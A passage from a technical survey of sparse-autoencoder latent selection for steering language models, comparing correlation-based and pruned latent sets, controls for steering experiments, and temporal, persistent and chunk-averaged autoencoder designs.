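$$r_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(z_j, y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(z_j)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's activation, or its maximum over tokens if the answer has several, and $y$ records whether the answer was successful. The method keeps the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer and steers with all of these at once, each at its average activation on successful answers. A pruned version first tests each latent alone on validation questions and drops those that don't raise accuracy.

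On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the full set raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent, and the pruned set raised it to 54.7. On a test of bias with ambiguous questions, the pruned set did better, scoring 66.0 per cent compared with 62.1 for the full set and 59.5 without steering.

Many of the selected latents have surface labels. For MMLU, one is for colons and semicolons and another is for full stops. For refusing harmful requests, the layer 1 latent is labelled "occurrences of the semicolon character" and has a correlation of 0.692 with refusal. The layer 25 latent, labelled "negative sentiments or refusals", has an only slightly higher correlation of 0.711. Refusals tend to use similar wording and punctuation, so a correlation with success has the same weakness as an activation difference.

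Some of the gain from steering on MMLU comes from the answer format. Gemma 2 2B often failed to answer with one of the letters A to D. In one run, restricting it to those letters raised accuracy from 52.23 to 55.39 per cent, while steering without the restriction raised it to 56.32. The restriction alone therefore reproduces about three quarters of the gain from steering.

Cho and colleagues argue that formatting isn't the main cause, because they kept 89 per cent of the average gain after removing the 11 latents with labels about punctuation, code or other structure. However, the remaining latents could also make the model answer with a letter, even if their labels mention medicine or chemistry. Comparing the steered and unsteered models when both can answer only A, B, C or D would show how much each set of latents improves the choice of answer.

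### Pruning latents one at a time

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, tried to make a model follow its prompt when the text contradicts what the model learned in training. The usual method ranks latents by mutual information with this behaviour and steers with dozens of them per layer. When they steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent alone, most had little effect, but a few worked better than the whole set. In layer 30, the most effective latent was fairly far down the ranking.

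Their method looks for latents on which many others converge:

1. Take the ten highest-ranking latents from each layer in a chosen range.
2. Amplify each one alone and record the five latents in each affected layer whose activation rises most.
3. Count how often each candidate appears among the latents that others activate.
4. Test the candidates with the highest counts on 200 development questions, and find the layer with the most effective one.
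5. Steer with the best candidates from that layer and the layers before it.

This left 8 to 15 latents per setting. Average accuracy over three models and two datasets was 66.8 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best method that steers many latents, a relative gain of 18 per cent. Much of the gain came from Gemma 2 9B on one dataset, where accuracy rose from 43.0 to 75.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute that rise partly to the older method's poor choice of layers. The average gain across the other five combinations of model and dataset was 5.6 percentage points.

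The smaller sets also harmed the model's performance less. On questions where the text and the model's knowledge agreed, Gemma 2 9B stayed at 99.2 per cent with the smaller set in one setting, compared with 76.8 per cent with the larger set. These results support testing latents individually before combining them. The paper lists latents by number without labels, so it is unclear how many of the discarded ones were surface latents.

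### When every candidate passes

Testing latents by their effect on the output can still exclude too few of them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) started with latents that were active on more safety-related prompts than neutral ones and kept the top 300. They then amplified each latent, added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all tokens, and discarded latents with a total below 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 met this threshold, which requires only half a per cent of the probability to move from some tokens to others.

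For the remaining latents, the team looked for the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, all 300 latents produced this increase at some strength up to 20. They didn't test random latents the same way, so it is unclear whether the selection found 300 refusal latents or almost any strong push makes this model refuse more often.

Their main finding was that latents whose decoder directions lie close to many others tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation was up to $-0.546$ in Gemma 2 9B, but weaker in Llama and absent in one late layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the Gemma 2 9B experiment, the neighbours of the easily steered latents were also better aligned with the average direction of the selected latents. Adding one decoder direction also pushes the activations partly along its neighbours, so a formatting latent could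 pass a refusal test because refusal latents lie nearby.

### Adding controls to a steering test

Suppose a researcher wants to know which latents make a model correct its own mistakes. A task measure could use 200 problems, each with the beginning of a solution that contains an error, and count how often the model abandons the error and reaches the right answer. This is better than counting the word "wait", which would reward the cue-word latent for producing its cue. The results might look like this:

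| Condition | Errors corrected, per cent | Fluent answers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 98 |
| Best of ten random latents | 36 | 95 |
| "Wait" added to the text | 45 | 98 |
| Comma latent | 30 | 94 |
| "Wait" latent | 44 | 96 |
| Backtracking latent | 58 | 96 |

In this invented example, the comma latent would pass an output test but has no effect on the task. The "wait" latent does better than the unsteered model and the random latents, but no better than the word itself. Only the backtracking latent does better than the word, by 13 percentage points, or 26 of the 200 problems in each condition. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points.

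The researcher should treat the random latents the same way as the selected ones. Both sets should have similar activation density, the vectors added to the model should have the same length, and their strength should be tuned on the same development questions. If the selected latent is the best of ten candidates, it should be compared with the best of ten random latents, because the highest of ten noisy results will usually look like an improvement. The researcher should run the final comparison on questions that were not used for selection or tuning.

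Random latents are a weak control when they ruin the output. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected latents with random ones, accuracy on MMLU fell from 52 to 6 per cent, or to 29 per cent when they restricted the model's answers to A to D. The selected latents therefore differ from random ones at that strength, but almost any harmless intervention would score above 6 per cent. In the reasoning experiments, by contrast, random latents raised accuracy almost as much as selected ones.

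Adding the cue word to the prompt, as a comparison, shows whether the latent does more than supply a familiar opening. This was doubtful for the arithmetic latent, because adding "Since" nearly matched its effect. The researcher should try several words and choose the best on the development questions, as for the latents. A latent that beats each word individually might still work by promoting many of them, which the researcher can check by blocking those words in the output and seeing whether the gain remains. For behaviours that an instruction can describe, a written request is another baseline. On AxBench, this baseline scored about twice as high as the best filtered latents.

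The task measure should also cover cases where the model should not show the behaviour. In one CorrSteer run, steering at the normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 per cent, but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2 to 22 per cent. At twice the strength, the model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, because its output had broken down. CorrSteer also reports the share of changed answers that got worse, which on MMLU was 21 per cent for steering and 41 per cent for fine-tuning, at similar accuracy.

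Fluency needs its own check, because a broken answer can satisfy a simple scorer. Khan and colleagues exclude an answer if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token occurs more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model assigns the text a very low probability. These rules removed about 24 per cent of the outputs at one layer. They would probably miss some of the failures in the "primary" example, because "education" and "primary" interrupt the runs of "school", and models often assign fairly high probability to repetitive text. A judge that reads a sample of the answers can catch such failures. Counting broken answers as failures is also safer than excluding them, since a latent that ruins most answers could otherwise get a high score from the few that remain.

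Testing a steered model on unrelated questions can reveal damage that doesn't show up on the main task. Zhang and colleagues ran MMLU while steering on every token rather than just the last prompt token. With the larger sets of latents, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 70 to 23 per cent, about the level of guessing, and the model produced fragments of web addresses. With the pruned sets, it scored between 60 and 67 per cent.

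## Training autoencoders on longer spans of text

The alternative to filtering out surface latents is to train a dictionary that has fewer of them. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 50 latents in one public SAE whose labels mention the word "the". It attributes them to the training loss, which treats each token independently. Meaning usually lasts for many tokens, while grammar changes from word to word, so a loss that covers several tokens at once might separate the two.

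### Making neighbouring tokens share latents

A Temporal SAE reserves the first 20 per cent of its latents for high-level information. These latents have to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can on their own, and the rest of the dictionary supplies what they miss. An extra loss term applies only to the high-level latents. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ are the high-level activations on the two tokens of pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the term is

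$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens swapped. It falls when adjacent tokens have similar high-level activations that differ from those of the other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, latents that never change would satisfy it.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, then used the latents to classify tokens from MMLU questions. The classifiers predicted the subject of the question (meaning), which question the token came from (context), and the token's part of speech (syntax). The team picked 1 to 20 latents for each classifier by activation difference, so the test closely resembles ordinary latent selection. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than two standard designs on meaning and context, with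 little or no loss on syntax, and reconstructed activations about as well.

On Pythia-160M, the team also compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy rose by 11 points on context and fell by 10 on syntax, but changed by only 2 on meaning. Accuracy at recognising which passage a token belongs to can therefore improve with little change in accuracy at recognising what the passage is about.

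The separation is also incomplete, because the high-level latents carry about as much syntactic information as the others. A better dictionary doesn't remove differences in length and style between the texts being compared. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers, one preferred by a human rater and one rejected, and ranked latents by the difference in activation between them. The top 15 latents for the rejected answers included "crime and malicious activities", but "transition words and phrases" came fourth and "the word the" came eleventh. Rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, and the team attributes latents such as the one for transition words to this difference.

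### Learning how long each latent should last

The 20 per cent split is a guess about how many latents should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each latent $j$ has an ordinary activation $a_j^{(t)}$ at token $t$ and a state $h_j^{(t)}$ that carries over from earlier tokens:

$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)}$$

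The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states. Each latent has its own $\lambda_j$, learned in training, and a high value is useful only if past activations help to reconstruct later tokens. Most latents learned low values. In Pythia-160M the median $\lambda_j$ was about 0.13, so a latent with that value keeps only about 13 per cent of its state after one token.

Luo and colleagues then found that the fastest latents fired disproportionately often on nouns, and the slowest on punctuation and conjunctions. A stop-word filter would tend to delete the slow latents, even though their states track the subject of the text. The team joined four sentences on different subjects and measured how similar the slow latents' states were from token to token. Average similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects. The gap was only 0.03 for the same latents' activations.

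Some of that difference comes from the averaging itself, since a running average makes nearby tokens look alike whatever it averages. A separate test provides more convincing evidence. A classifier using the states of the slowest latents predicted the current subject almost as well as one using latents that the team had chosen with the subject labels. This supports the earlier warning that a latent can fire on punctuation and still carry information about the preceding text. But slow latents are harder to label. On Gemma 2 2B, their labels scored 0.79 for predicting activations, compared with 0.89 for fast latents.

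In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead split each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier text and a part that is new. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, this method added about a billion parameters and reconstructed activations less accurately.

### Averaging a span before encoding it

A simpler change is to average the activation vectors over a span of text and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. An SAE reduces its error most by encoding the directions that vary most, and averaging changes which directions those are. If 10 per cent of tokens are commas, and each comma adds 8 to the activation vector along some direction, that direction has a variance of $8^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 5.76$ across single tokens. In averages over 100 tokens, it varies only with the number of commas. If that number has a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier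 example, the variance is $(8 \times 4 / 100)^2$, or about 0.10. A direction for the topic that stays constant over the 100 tokens keeps all its variance. However, averaging shrinks the effect of a change of course that affects only one token as much as it shrinks the effect of a comma.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over single turns of chat conversations. For eight traits, including sycophancy and a theatrical style, they listed the ten latents with the highest ratio of average activation on responses with the trait to average activation on responses without it. Of the 80 latents from an ordinary SAE, five have labels that mention punctuation, such as "Exclamation marks and sentence-ending punctuation tokens" for sycophancy. None of the 80 labels from the turn-averaged SAE mention punctuation, though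 a few mention numbered lists or bullet points.

The labels may make this difference look larger than it is. The labelling model was shown which tokens activated each latent in the ordinary SAE, but only whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE. A turn-averaged latent that responds to exclamation marks could easily get a label about enthusiasm.

Averaging also discards detail. Given a list of a turn's active latents, a judge picked the right turn out of ten 95.0 per cent of the time with the ordinary SAE and 73.9 per cent with the turn-averaged one. When asked which list described a turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents in 87.9 per cent of comparisons. That preference depends on the judge's settings. In a separate check, the turn-averaged latents' win rate fell from 83.1 to 49.1 per cent when Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer.

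A fixed span can also split the unit of interest, such as a reasoning step. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore encodes one reasoning step at a time, together with the steps before it, so that the latents describe what the new step adds.

### Mean-Chunk, Cross-Chunk and Joint-Chunk

Wang and colleagues applied averaging to ordinary text and also varied what the SAE has to predict. They took pairs of adjacent chunks, A and B, from the same document, each between 32 and 512 tokens long. The model processed each chunk separately, so neither could influence the other's activations. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activation vectors of the two chunks, and $f$ stands for the encoder and decoder together, the main loss terms are

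$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mean}} = \lVert f(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert f(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2+\lVert f(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2\bigr)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Joint}} = 0.8\,\frac{\lVert f(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}}+0.2\,\frac{\lVert f_{\text{half}}(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average of its input chunk, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. Joint-Chunk does both, but $f_{\text{half}}$ uses only the first half of the latents to predict the neighbour. The constants $b$ put the two errors on a common scale.

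Mean-Chunk still benefits from encoding any wording or formatting that affects the average. Cross-Chunk doesn't benefit from encoding details that appear in only one chunk, but it can still use formatting that continues through a document, since a page of bullet points is often followed by more.

The team trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using one billion tokens of the Pile. For comparison, they trained an ordinary token-level SAE and a Temporal SAE on the same text, each also with 65,536 latents.

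### A census of high-level latents

To estimate how many latents represent concepts, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each dictionary. A language-model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages that strongly activated each latent, all from different documents. It didn't know which SAE the latent came from or how strong the activations were. A latent counted as high-level if it met three conditions:

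- one semantic or functional concept was the best explanation of the pattern
- that concept fitted at least six of the ten passages
- no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern by itself

Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, markup, punctuation and local grammar.

Mean-Chunk had 348 high-level latents out of 1,000, or 34.8 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent for the ordinary SAE. Sampling error is about 3 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But nearly two thirds of Mean-Chunk's latents were not high-level, so a researcher who uses it still has to check individual latents.

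The Temporal SAE scored 16.8 per cent, no better than the ordinary one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Bhalla and colleagues, because only a fifth of the Temporal SAE's latents are meant to be high-level and the census sampled the whole dictionary. The census may also underrate token-level SAEs in general, because without activation values the judge may not be able to tell which word in a passage activated a latent, and so may miss a narrow concept.

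### Detecting backtracking without cue words

Wang and colleagues also tested whether latents detect reasoning when the usual cue words are missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. The team used 400 passages of each kind to find the latent in each dictionary that best separated that kind from the others and from ordinary text. They set each latent's detection threshold so that at most 5 per cent of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. DeepSeek then rewrote each of the remaining 100 passages of each kind twice, once to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to remove the reasoning but keep cue words.

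With the cue words removed, Mean-Chunk detected 66 per cent of the backtracking passages. Both token-level SAEs detected under 5 per cent, which is about as often as their latents may fire on ordinary documents. Their backtracking latents had apparently learned the cue words. Mean-Chunk's result is encouraging, given that no reasoning latent passed the tests by Ma and colleagues, but its latents haven't been tested with the same search for counterexamples.

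The team scores each SAE on the two rewrites by averaging its detection rate for reasoning without cues and its rejection rate for cues without reasoning. A detector that never fires would score 50 per cent. Across all five kinds of reasoning, the ordinary SAE scored 46.6 per cent and the Temporal SAE 25.9. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, with more weight on predicting the neighbour, scored between 59.2 and 64.0, which is better than never firing but far from reliable.

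The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, where cue words were allowed. If the text to be searched usually contains "wait" or "therefore", a latent that responds to those words will find more of it.

The rewrites favour the chunk-level SAEs because they take the words that most activated the token-level latents out of the cue-free passages and insert them into the passages without reasoning. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that people searching for reasoning will often meet text without obvious cues. But nobody wrote passages designed to mislead the chunk-level latents, for instance by matching their usual topic or tone. The original passages also had to spread the reasoning over at least two 128-token chunks, and a change of course that takes only half a sentence would be a harder test for an SAE that averages.

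Pooling also explains part of the difference. When the team averaged the ordinary SAE's activations within 128-token chunks and reset the threshold, its latent rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages with backtracking cues but no backtracking. But it detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages. A researcher can therefore get some of the resistance to cue words from an existing SAE by changing the pooling, but the latent will miss considerably more real backtracking.

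### When to train a new dictionary

The computation can be modest. Der and colleagues made one pass over 1.6 million turns in about an hour and a half on four H100 processors, using activations they had already saved. The bigger drawback is that a new dictionary comes without labels, published tests or other people's experience of which latents to distrust.

A chunk-level latent also can't show where in a span something happens. The shortest chunks in training were 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. Such an SAE can't accurately reconstruct the activations at single tokens either. When Der and colleagues tried this with their turn-averaged SAE, its error was 1.8 times the average squared size of the activations, worse than predicting zero every time. Their nested SAE reduces this problem by training half the latents to reconstruct the average and the whole dictionary to reconstruct tokens.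 It reconstructed tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but its latents were judged the more complete description of a turn in only 31.5 per cent of comparisons.

The evidence for chunk-level SAEs comes from one layer of one model, and two models from the same developer wrote the reasoning passages and did the judging. It isn't known whether the census result would hold in the Gemma and Llama models that most selection studies use.

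An existing SAE with filters is the practical choice for most studies that need a few latents, because screening a shortlist of 100 with a judge and some steering runs takes less work than training, labelling and testing a new dictionary. Token-level latents are also better suited to behaviours that last only a few words and to experiments that intervene at a particular token. Training on longer spans makes more sense when the behaviour extends over several sentences and its wording varies, or when every candidate from the existing SAE has failed a paraphrase test, since stricter filters can't help in that case.
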